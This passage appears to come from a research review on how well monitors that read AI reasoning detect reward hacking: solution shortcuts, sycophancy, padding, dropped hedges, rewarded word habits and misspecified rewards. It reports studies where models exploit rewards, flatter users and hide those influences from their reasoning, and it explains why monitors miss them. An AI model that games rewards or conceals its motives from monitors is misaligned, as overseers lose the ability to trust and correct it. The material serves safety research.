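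To test whether a monitor could recognise shortcuts, Ren and colleagues had subject experts label 300 written solutions. A panel of three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then read the problems and solutions and voted, with no model judging its own work. The panel caught 63 of the 103 shortcuts the experts had confirmed (61% recall) and flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%). These rates give a g-mean² of about 0.51, where 1 is a perfect score.

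Recall was 76% in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry. This may be because shortcuts are harder to recognize in chemistry. In mathematics, a model may write out its search, and one wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed." The most common shortcut in chemistry is to propose a plausible compound, often from memory, and check that it fits the data. When written out, this looks much like working out the compound from the data.

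Ren and colleagues then ran the panel on 3,528 solutions from eleven models. It flagged 8% of the correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11% from Kimi K3, 21% from GPT-5.5 and 24% from Claude Opus 4.8. Ren and colleagues describe all such rates as minimums, because the shortcuts the panel missed in the labelled set outnumbered its false alarms. But shortcuts made up about 35% of that set. If they made up only 10% of a model's solutions, the same error rates would lead the panel to flag about 21% of that model's solutions. The false-alarm rate must vary, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. The true figures could therefore be higher or lower than the reported ones.

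One experiment suggests that the flags identify real shortcuts. Ren and colleagues told three of the strongest models to avoid shortcuts and to say so if they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of this instruction, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Most of the lost answers became refusals. The share of solutions that were both correct and unflagged fell only slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, but it should have risen if the models could easily have derived the answers they had been guessing.

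The 61% recall probably still overstates how many shortcuts a monitor would catch. The experts, like the panel, saw only the written solutions, not the reasoning that preceded them. If a model guessed an answer and then wrote a convincing derivation, the experts would have labelled the solution clean, and the panel's failure to flag it would have counted as correct.

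## How well do monitors catch sycophancy?

Sycophancy is a reward model exploit only when the reward model scores agreement above correction. A model may also agree for other reasons, such as habits learned in pretraining. Most monitoring studies do not separate these causes, so it helps to know how often the reward model favours agreement.

### Where agreement earns more

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from public test sets and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each prompt, they had a model write 128 answers, telling it to endorse the mistake in 64 and correct it in the rest. Publicly available reward models scored all the answers. A prompt's reward tilt is the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the corrective ones. The tilt was positive on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged the model's first answer ("Are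 you sure?") than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong one.

On most prompts, these reward models preferred the correction. To see whether tilt predicts behaviour, Shapira and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As they sampled more answers, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt. The same reward model can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less on others.

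Tilt has little effect on a model that is already sure of its answer. When training is weak, their result simplifies to:

change in agreement rate ≈ β × p(1 − p) × tilt

Here p is how often the model agreed before training, and β is again the strength of training. With β at 0.5 and a tilt of 0.4, training would raise agreement by about 5 percentage points in a model that agreed half the time, but by only 0.4 points in one that agreed 2% of the time. Training on a reward model therefore increases sycophancy mainly on questions where the model was already inconsistent, which are also the questions where it is hardest to say which answers a monitor should have flagged.

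### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI, cited by Shapira and colleagues, said that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward model becomes more sycophantic when the ratings come from users rather than independent annotators, because users are judging answers to their own questions, and someone with a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that agrees with it.

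Users, not a monitor, discovered GPT-4o's sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that the model's manner was slightly off, but the company's evaluations and a small user trial looked good. None of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy. GPT-4o also answers without first writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only reasoning would have had nothing to read. The case shows that reward-driven sycophancy can get through ordinary testing, but it doesn't show how well monitors catch it.

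### Taking the user's side in a dispute

OpenAI's evaluation suite tests sycophancy with Scruples, a set of real anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The model has to judge whether the narrator was in the wrong. In one version, Guan and colleagues present the same anecdote either as somebody else's or as the user's own. In two others, they add the user's opinion that the narrator was right or wrong.

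Guan and colleagues told the monitor what the cue was and asked whether it influenced the answer. They did this even for the control runs, where the model never saw a cue, so that the monitor couldn't score well just by noticing which prompts contained one. They also wrote some examples by hand in which the model mentions the cue and gives the matching answer, but for unrelated reasons. The monitor rarely flagged these, so it seems to do more than search for a mention of the cue. A monitor in ordinary use would have a harder task, because nobody would tell it which sentence of the prompt might have influenced the answer.

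The Scruples tests measure influence from any source. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* applies a rebuilt version to models trained against verifiers. Verifiers do not reward flattery, so any sycophancy the tests detect probably came from earlier training. A shift in a model's verdict is not necessarily an error, since people can reasonably disagree about who was in the wrong.

### Stated and implied preferences

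An assistant with access to a user's email can infer the user's politics, and may adjust its answers without being asked. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, built a test called FACE-Eval to study this. It has 5,000 prompts that ask for help with a decision, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and that contain information about the user's preferences. An explicit cue summarises the preference, while an implicit cue is raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer it. The cue appears either in the user's message or in a tool result. Another 100 prompts contain no cue.

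Gema and colleagues had a language model check whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Merely mentioning the user's politics did not count. They then calculated how often models followed the preference silently:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning admits it)

If half of all answers follow the cue and the reasoning discloses this in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers follow the cue with no disclosure in the reasoning.

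Across 15 open-weight models, 43% to 58% of answers followed the cue, depending on how it was delivered. Every model acknowledged following the cue more often when it was explicit than when it was implicit, and more often when it was in the user's message than when it was in a tool result. The rate of following the cue without acknowledging it was about 5 percentage points higher on average for implicit cues, and 3 to 21 points higher for cues in tool results than for cues in user messages, depending on the model.

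Models admit to following explicit cues more often than implicit ones, and this doesn't seem to be because implicit cues are harder to understand. Gema and colleagues asked eleven of the models which preference each cue revealed, and every model was right more than 80% of the time. After adjusting for how clear the models found each cue, they still found that models admitted to following explicit cues 13 to 14 points more often. Telling the models to credit every source of information did not reliably help. For some models, it narrowed the difference between messages and tool results only because they more often followed cues in messages without admitting it.

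Gema and colleagues then gave the transcripts to a monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, without telling it what the cue was. With the full transcripts, it reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73. Adding the reasoning to the prompt and answer raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it was in a tool result. The reasoning helped a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, slightly more, raising its score by 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition.

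METR's best monitor scored 0.96 on reward hacking, but the labels in the two studies are not equally reliable. Gema and colleagues counted an answer as tailored if it followed the cue and the model had taken no firm position without the cue. Some of those answers could have matched the cue by chance, so even a perfect monitor would score below 1. Some tailoring is also harmless. For example, one of the five kinds of preference in FACE-Eval is whether the user is an expert or a novice, which a good assistant should take into account.

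Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues got more encouraging results with FACE-Eval in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (October 2026), where they tested whether training models to reason briefly would hide their sycophancy. They trained three small open models with several kinds of length pressure and gave a monitor only the reasoning. The reasoning became up to 70% shorter, but no model's g-mean² fell more than 0.08 below that of its untrained version. Even the shortest reasoning tended to open with a summary of the user's profile and connect the answer to it. One example starts "Since Greg is left leaning" and then predicts what Greg would emphasise.

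The monitor scored lower on implicit cues than on explicit ones throughout. Implicit cues also had less influence on the answers of the untrained models:

| Model | Rise in matching answers, explicit cue | Rise in matching answers, implicit cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46 points | 27 points |
| Olmo3-7B | 40 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 34 points | 24 points |

Weak cues tend to inflate corrected recall, which is part of g-mean², so the monitor's disadvantage on implicit cues may be larger than its scores show.

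The two studies are compatible because Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether the reasoning alone reveals the influence, while Gema and colleagues tested how much the reasoning helps a monitor that can already see the user's profile and the answer. If the profile describes a conservative and the answer takes the conservative side, the monitor can guess that the answer was sycophantic without reading the reasoning.

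### Which cues models mention

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, compared a user's opinion with six other kinds of hint. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Mehta counted how often models chose that answer and searched their responses for words suggesting they had noticed the hint.

| Kind of hint | Example | Followed | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A textbook gives B | 40.9% | 71.8% |
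| Expert | A domain expert marked B | 14.5% | 56.4% |
| Majority | 87% of people selected B | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| User's opinion | A user who is usually correct believes B | 45.5% | 43.6% |
| Metadata | A tag marks B as verified | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| System | A system message confirms B | 8.2% | 39.1% |
| Confidence | A label gives B high confidence | 11.8% | 36.4% |

Models followed the user hint and the textbook hint about equally often, since a difference of 5 points is within sampling error for roughly 110 trials of each kind. But they mentioned the textbook far more often than the user. This suggests that models are less open about deferring to a user than about deferring to an equally persuasive authority. Mehta writes in the abstract that models report user-preference hints least, but models mentioned three other kinds even less often.

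The 43.6% is the share of all trials in which models mentioned the user's opinion, including trials in which they didn't follow it. It doesn't measure the share of sycophantic answers that a monitor could catch. Out of about 110 trials, models followed the user's opinion in 50 and mentioned it in 48. Those 48 trials could include almost all of the 50 sycophantic answers or none of them.

The word search was also crude, because it counted phrases such as "note that", which can appear in reasoning about anything. Mehta did not check its accuracy by hand. A user who is "usually correct" is also a reasonable source of evidence, so a model that follows this hint may be weighing evidence badly rather than trying to please anyone.

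### Arguments for the answer the user wants

Reasoning affects how often a model is sycophantic, as well as how visible the sycophancy is. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. Some prompts included a wrong suggestion from the user, and others attributed it to a Stanford professor. Reasoning usually made the models less sycophantic. On questions that Qwen-2.5-7B had answered correctly without a suggestion, it switched to the user's wrong answer 38% of the time without reasoning and 8% of the time with it. Reasoning lowered this rate from 5.5% to 1.3% for o3-mini but raised it from 8% to 17% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

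All six models gave in to the user more often on questions they had already got wrong without the suggestion. This fits the formula above, in which reward tilt most affects a model that is unsure.

When models did give in, their reasoning often hid the influence. Feng and colleagues looked at the sycophantic answers of three open models and found different patterns for different kinds of question:

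- On questions with a right answer, the reasoning most often supported one option, or none, and then abruptly concluded with the user's. Less often, it reached the user's answer through a calculation error or an invented fact.
- On questions of opinion, it usually listed the advantages of the user's preferred side and ignored the drawbacks.

A monitor could spot a calculation error and still miss the sycophancy behind it, because models also make mistakes when nobody has suggested an answer. Sycophancy is even harder to recognize in a one-sided argument, since a model that sincerely held the opinion could write the same paragraph. The length, sentence structure and emotional tone of the reasoning barely changed when the prompt contained a suggestion, so a monitor could not rely on those either. Feng and colleagues call some of this reasoning deceptive, but their results don't show that the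 models were trying to deceive anyone, because a suggestion could make a model more likely to accept a faulty step without the model planning to hide why.

Feng and colleagues also examined the opposite cases, where a model would have given in if it had answered directly but resisted after reasoning. The reasoning usually neither mentioned the suggestion nor spent extra effort rejecting it. Reasoning that never mentions the user is therefore weak evidence about whether the user had any effect.

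Mentioning the cue does not always reveal its influence either. In a second experiment, Lewis-Lim et al. added a sentence to medical questions saying that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong option, or that doctors most frequently diagnosed it. A monitor reading only the reasoning scored 0.87 on the untrained Qwen3-4B and 0.62 after the most severe length training. The shortened reasoning often still mentioned the colleagues, but as confirmation of a clinical argument, so the monitor had little evidence that they had caused the answer. A sycophantic model could treat a user's opinion in the same way.

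### Where agreement enters the reasoning

If the reasoning contains the step that leads to the user's answer, a good enough monitor might find it. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, looked for such steps in five models that answer questions about images. They kept only the questions each model had answered correctly, then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways. A bare statement of the wrong answer was the most effective, and on average the models adopted it 58% of the time. They adopted the wrong answer 45% of the time when it came with a claim of authority.

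A panel of language models judged the reasoning and the final answer separately. The two nearly always matched, and their rates of sycophancy differed by only about 1.4 percentage points on average. However, the panel knew the correct answer and could compare the reasoning with what the same model had written before the user interfered. A monitor of real conversations would have neither advantage, so these results show that sycophancy is present in the reasoning but not that a monitor would recognise it.

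Islam and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning determined the answer. They took cases where a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with its own earlier, correct reasoning, and let it answer again with the user's message still in place. This corrected 79.2% of the answers on mathematics problems with diagrams, but only 31.4% on yes-or-no questions about pathology images. The earlier reasoning probably stated the correct answer, so some models may have copied it. Still, the gap between the tasks suggests that the answer depends more on the reasoning when the model has to derive it. On the pathology questions, a monitor could read sound reasoning from a model that still sides with the user.

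Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, traced agreement to individual sentences in four small reasoning models. The models received science questions at the end of conversations in which the user had described personal worries and then suggested a wrong answer. For each sentence in the reasoning, Duszenko had the model continue 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it:

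importance = share correct from before the sentence − share correct from after it

If 16 of the 20 continuations are right without the sentence and 4 are right with it, its importance is 0.6. Duszenko calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and suggested that plate boundaries cause tidal waves and sedimentation. The model first favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but brought up the tsunami in its fifth sentence and switched to the user's answer.

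In the model that Duszenko studied most closely, these anchors were most common between 5% and 15% of the way through the reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the end could miss them. The word "user" was ten times as common in these sentences as in those that committed the model to a correct answer, which should help a monitor. However, the most common type, at 41%, was a plausible but false scientific argument. Another 22% treated the user's suggestion as something the answer had to respect, and 6% put supporting the user ahead of being right. These two types are probably much easier to recognise as sycophancy than the false scientific arguments.

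Duszenko also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations. The probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that led to correct answers with 74–85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For the sentences with the largest effects, the probes did better than simple word-based classifiers that saw only the text. Some evidence of sycophancy may therefore be in the activations but missing from the text, though Duszenko did not compare the probes with a capable monitor.

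### Flattery without a cue

Almost all of these experiments plant something in the prompt, such as an opinion, a profile or a wrong answer. A monitor can then look for the planted item in the reasoning and check whether the answer matches it. A habit learned from a reward model may have no such trigger. For example, suppose preference training has taught an assistant to praise every business plan, whatever the user says about it, because people rate praise more highly. Its reasoning might only list the plan's strengths.

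A cue experiment would not count flattery as sycophancy if the assistant gives it regardless of the user's cues. If the assistant praises 90% of plans when the user sounds proud of them and 90% when the user sounds indifferent, the measured effect is zero and the evaluation discards the question. The definition that Shapira and colleagues use also excludes such flattery, because it requires the user to have signalled a false belief. They warn that even agreement can be hard to detect, since a reply can endorse a view through what it emphasises.

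Researchers could compare the assistant with a version from before preference training to measure how much more often it now gives praise. Both they and the monitor would still need an independent judgment of each plan to identify undeserved praise. Recall on planted cues probably overstates how much of this flattery a monitor would catch, because the monitor would have to detect it without a sentence in the prompt that explains the praise.

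## Does the reasoning reveal padding and other stylistic exploits?

A word count alone can't identify padding, because it doesn't show why an answer is long. A model may write 600 words about planning a wedding because the user needs them, or because long answers earned more reward in training. The evidence for padding comes from comparing many answers from before and after training.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model. The average answer grew from 142 to 341 tokens (words or pieces of words), while overlap with reference summaries rose only from 22.8 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale. They then repeated the training with a detector that reduced the reward for suspicious answers. The average answer was then 157 tokens and the overlap was 25.0,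 so most of the extra length in the first run was probably padding.

Averages like these can't be used to identify the padded answers, just as a cue experiment can't be used to tell which answers the cue caused. Some answers may also be longer because training taught the model to include useful detail.

### What reward models favour now

Early studies of preference training found that models raised their scores by writing more and that their answers grew longer as training went on, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues. Developers have since tried to remove this bias toward length, and some have overcorrected.

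*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and a right answer of similar length (184 and 171 words on average), and a language model then padded the right one to about 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would pick the right answer equally often at either length. The oldest of the five, built on a model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the shorter versions but picked the right answer much more often once it was padded. Several newer reward models had the opposite bias, and more often scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

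A monitor that looks for long answers could therefore miss the exploit, because a model trained against one of the newer reward models might learn to leave out steps in mathematics problems. The direction of the length bias may depend on the task, since on a broader benchmark the score from one of these reward models still tended to rise with length.

All five reward models also penalised hedging. They usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the same phrase to right answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues found smaller biases too, such as weakly favouring or penalising text that resembled a particular language model's writing.

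A missing hedge is harder to notice than padding, because the reader has to know how sure the model was. A monitor that reads the reasoning could compare any doubts there with the confidence of the answer. Fein and colleagues tested only reward models, so they had no reasoning to examine.

### A bonus for one word

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained small models to write out their reasoning before answering ordinary chat requests. A reward model scored only the answer. For comparison, they trained matching models that answered directly.

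To see which kind of model would exploit a flawed reward sooner, they added a bonus of 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of the reward, to any answer containing the word "absolutely". The prompts didn't mention the bonus. Training usually compared eight answers to each prompt. If only one contains the word and all eight are otherwise equally good, that answer scores 5.96 points above the group's average, so training makes the word more likely.

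| Training step | Runs with the word, non-thinking model | Runs with the word, thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The thinking model picked up the habit sooner, even though it used the word less often at the start. Its reasoning may have helped by letting it plan the word, for instance by deciding to open with "Absolutely!" The model may also learn any rewarded habit faster. Bhaskar and colleagues did not measure whether the reasoning mentioned the word or the bonus, so we don't know whether a monitor reading it would have caught the exploit.

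Even if the model had planned the word in its reasoning, a monitor might have missed the exploit. Unlike a coding agent, which can open the test file and discuss what would pass, this model had no way to look up the bonus. It might have reasoned that the answer called for an enthusiastic opening, which a monitor would probably accept as a choice of tone. Counting how often the word appeared in a few hundred answers would have exposed the habit.

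Bhaskar and colleagues also measured how training with the ordinary reward model, without the bonus, changed four features of the answers:

| Feature | Change, non-thinking model | Change, thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +166 words | +170 words |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Answers that end with engagement bait | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Answers that praise themselves | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

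Engagement bait here means a closing line that invites the user to continue, such as an offer to explain more ways to do something. Self-praise includes phrases such as "Here is a comprehensive response". The thinking model added fewer bullet points but more engagement bait and self-praise, which Bhaskar and colleagues consider subtler.

It is unclear how much of this is exploitation, because they did not measure how much reward each feature earned. They also had people blindly rank answers to 50 prompts, including very short answers from a larger Llama model. People preferred the thinking model's longer answers to the short ones 60% of the time, but preferred the short ones to the non-thinking model's longer answers just as often. With only 50 prompts, either result could be chance, so the ranking doesn't show whether the extra 170 words were padding.

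Bhaskar and colleagues examined the reasoning for another purpose, using a language model to compare the plans that their best model wrote before and after training. The trained model more often listed the user's constraints first, grouped related ideas, and revised earlier parts of its plan. They point out that good writers do the same. Their comparison looked for recurring styles of planning, so it could easily have missed an occasional remark about what scores well.

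If stylistic exploits appear in a model's reasoning, they probably look like ordinary editing. A plan to add a section on costs and end with a question reads the same whether it helps the user or only raises the score. Reasoning can also contradict the answer. In a word-limit task by Yan and Hewitt, models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit but wrote up to three times that many words.

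### Goblins at OpenAI

OpenAI's models accidentally developed a habit much like the one with "absolutely" and began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the mentions were especially common when users chose a personality setting called "Nerdy", which told the model to be playful. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs with and without these words. One reward signal had been scoring answers that mentioned the creatures higher than otherwise similar answers.

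Searching for words was only partly effective. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* identifies raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but reports that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A word can be evidence of an exploit in one answer and normal in another, as with the command exit(0) in coding runs.

The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI retired the setting in March, after launching GPT-5.4, but mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the setting. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data used to fine-tune that model. A model that learns a habit by imitating such examples may never have been rewarded for it, so it may have no thoughts about reward for its reasoning to reveal. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered the training data.

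### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Removing a reward for one habit can push a model towards a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this by training a small Llama model with a penalty on length:

new reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With the length penalty λ at 8, cutting 50 tokens is worth 4 points. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither figure. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the correction had worked.

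The answers probably got shorter because the model dropped hedges, which lower the score from a reward model that penalises uncertainty. A monitor looking for padding would have reported an improvement. The model in this experiment doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, so we don't know whether reasoning would have exposed the change.

Developers usually check a correction by running the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from this check can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the problem elsewhere. Their proof uses four starting models that share the same fixed answers, reward model and correction, but training has a different outcome for each. The outcome depends on which features occur together in the answers each model tends to write. For example, if a model's short answers also tend to be its confident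 ones, a penalty on length will favour confidence too.

To detect the problem, developers have to sample answers from models trained with and without the correction, then compare the answers' quality and other traits. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without replacing it with another.

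Even length bias is easy to mismeasure. In one test by Lamparth and colleagues, a correction developed by Huang and colleagues reduced the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction. Pooling different prompts had hidden this preference, which matters because training compares a model's answers with other answers to the same prompt.

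Length and sycophancy can also be linked. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after they adjusted for the model and the post. Penalizing length could therefore encourage agreement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment.

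### Detecting exploits inside the reward model

Lamparth and colleagues also cite a finding by Beigi and colleagues that sycophancy and length exploits look alike inside a reward model. Beigi and colleagues built a detector that reads the reward model's internal activations as it scores an answer, but not the reasoning of the model that wrote the answer. They trained the detector against a second model, which learned to earn high scores without being flagged.

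A detector trained on sycophancy could also recognise length exploits, and vice versa, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Detectors transferred much less well to or from cheating on coding tasks, such as hardcoding outputs, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62. When Beigi and colleagues used the sycophancy detector to reduce rewards during training, the average answer also became shorter, falling from 347 tokens to 178.

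A reward model supplied the reward in all three cases, so the coding exploits must have looked different because of what the answers contained, not because they exploited a verifier. A detector trained on flattery might similarly fail on a reward model exploit that involved code.

Beigi and colleagues compared their detector, which read activations, with GPT-4, which read only the text of each answer. They used 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model gave the two groups almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4 gave the genuine answers an average of 0.78 and the exploits 0.34, while the detector gave them 0.89 and 0.21. The text therefore contained considerable evidence of exploitation, and the activations seem to have contained more. But the genuine answers came from an existing dataset and the exploits from the model trained to cheat, so both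 GPT-4 and the detector may have partly been recognising the source of the answers.

The detector's error rates on high-reward answers correspond to a g-mean² of 0.85 for sycophancy, 0.89 for padding and 0.89 for coding exploits. These small differences suggest that sycophancy and padding are not inherently much harder to detect than coding exploits. But these answers must have been easier to classify than those in the transfer tests, where the detector's AUROC was only 0.84 even on the coding exploits it had trained on.

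A bias detected in this way can still be hard to remove. Fein and colleagues reduced length and hedging biases by deleting a single direction from a reward model's activations. The same method failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right.

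## What happens when one experiment tests both kinds of exploit?

Monitors seem to detect test tampering better than sycophancy, but the evidence comes from separate studies that used different monitors and labelled runs differently. A fairer comparison would train the same models on several flawed rewards and have one monitor read all their reasoning. Two studies come close. Yan and Hewitt (October 2026) compared flawed rewards for length, judging and coding, and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compared leaked answers with bugs in the reward function.

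### Three rewards that pay for the wrong thing

Yan and Hewitt trained three open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. For each of three tasks, they wrote a true reward for following the prompt's instructions and a misspecified reward for something else.

In the length task, the model answers an ordinary request and has to stay within a word limit. The true reward is 1 for an answer within the limit and 0 for a longer one, and the misspecified reward is the reverse. Yan and Hewitt set each model's limit so that about 90% of its answers fell within it before training. The limits were 909 words for gpt-oss-20b, 1,351 for Nemotron and 1,472 for gpt-oss-120b.

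In the judging task, the model reads two answers to a question, one labelled as Gemini's and the other as Claude's, and divides one point between them. People had rated the two answers equally good. If g is the share that the model gives to the Gemini answer, both rewards have the same form:

reward = 1 − |g − t|

The target t is 0.5 for the true reward and 0.9 for the misspecified one. A model that gives Gemini 0.9 of the point therefore earns 0.6 from the true reward and 1 from the misspecified one. Yan and Hewitt count a verdict as an exploit if it gives Gemini more than 0.7 of the point, because it is then closer to 0.9 than to 0.5.

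In the coding task, the model writes a program to solve a problem from LeetCode, a programming practice website. The program then runs against ten tests, which the model cannot see or edit. The true reward is 1 if the program passes all ten. The misspecified reward is 1 if it passes at least one and fails at least one, so a correct program gets no reward.

Yan and Hewitt trained one copy of each model on the misspecified reward and another, the control, on the true reward. They repeated every run with three random seeds. The controls almost never exceeded the word limit or favoured Gemini. The controls passed only some of the tests on 11–15% of the coding problems, presumably because of ordinary mistakes.

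This is like a cue experiment, except that the researchers change the training instead of the prompt. Both copies of a model get identical prompts, so a monitor can't succeed by finding a planted hint in the prompt and then looking for it in the reasoning. The main monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the task and the reasoning but not the answer, and had to decide whether the model was pursuing the stated aim or a different one.

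### How often the monitor noticed

The models trained on misspecified rewards exploited them in 87% of their answers on average, and GPT-5.6-Luna flagged only 18% of the exploits. The table gives its g-mean² for each model and that of a weaker monitor, GPT-4.1-mini. The ± figures show how much the scores varied between seeds.

| Task | Model | Exploit rate | g-mean², GPT-5.6-Luna | g-mean², GPT-4.1-mini |
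|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 0.23 ± 0.17 | 0.05 ± 0.06 |
| Length | Nemotron | 100% | 0.08 ± 0.11 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
| Judging | gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
| Judging | gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Judging | Nemotron | 93% | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Coding | gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 0.27 ± 0.27 | 0.15 ± 0.17 |
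| Coding | gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 0.20 ± 0.16 | 0.15 ± 0.19 |
| Coding | Nemotron | 59% | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

Averaged over the three models, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 0.21 on length, 0.16 on coding and 0.02 on judging. If verifier exploits were always easier to see, it should have scored highest on coding. All three averages are below what a monitor would score by flagging half of all runs at random, which is 0.25 on length and judging and about 0.3 on coding. The random score is higher on coding because the correction for exploits that would have occurred anyway raises recall there by 22–34%. It makes no difference on the other two tasks, where the controls almost never showed the behaviour. Without the correction, GPT-5.6-Luna's coding score would have been even further below its length score.

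The difference between length and coding is too small to rely on. For gpt-oss-20b on the coding task, the variation between seeds was as large as the average score. Which task scores higher also depends on the monitor, as GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.10 on coding and only 0.03 on length. The clearest result is that neither monitor could detect the biased judging.

The coding scores varied so much because training sometimes reduced the two gpt-oss models' reasoning to short phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, with nothing to check. In other runs, the models kept writing long reasoning that included a draft of the program, so the monitor could check the draft against the problem, find the bug and flag the run. The same model with the same reward could be fairly easy or almost impossible to monitor, depending on the random seed.

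Even the monitor's successes on coding may have had little to do with detecting intent. A monitor that flags a run because the draft contains a bug might flag an honest mistake just as readily. This differs from the runs in which a coding agent stated its intent to skip the tests.

On the length task, the reasoning mostly discussed staying within the limit. The stronger monitor did better mainly because it noticed when the reasoning listed very many topics to cover, a sign that the answer would be too long. On the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written each answer, so the stronger monitor had nothing more to find. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.6-Luna as the monitor raised g-mean² by only 0.09 on average across all three tasks.

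A single biased verdict would be hard to recognise, because a judge might score one answer 0.9 and the other 0.1 on merit. But anyone who compared a few hundred verdicts with the labels would see that Gemini almost always won.

### Information that the monitor did not use

Low recall could mean that the reasoning contained no sign of the exploit or that the monitor missed one. To find out how much the reasoning determined the answer, Yan and Hewitt gave the exploiting models' reasoning to the original, untrained models, which then wrote the answers.

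On the length task, the untrained models then exceeded the limit 85–93% of the time. So the reasoning must have contained most of what makes an answer too long, even though it discussed keeping the answer short. The long lists of topics were probably the cause. A monitor could in principle learn to estimate an answer's length from such a list, but neither of these monitors did so reliably.

The same test on coding gave exploit rates of 26–36%, well below the trained models' 59–67%, so much of what made the trained models' programs fail was missing from their reasoning. On judging, the rates were 75–93%, but mainly because the reasoning often ended with the final scores, which the untrained model copied. Those scores would have shown a monitor the verdict but not the bias behind it.

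Perhaps the length exploit was hard to see because the prompt set a word limit, which the model then wrote about. Yan and Hewitt tested this by removing the limit from the prompt and keeping the reward for exceeding it. The revised prompt is also closer to how padding usually arises, since most users don't set a word limit.

| Model | g-mean² with the limit in the prompt | g-mean² without it |
|---|---|---|
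| gpt-oss-20b | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.23 | 0.37 |
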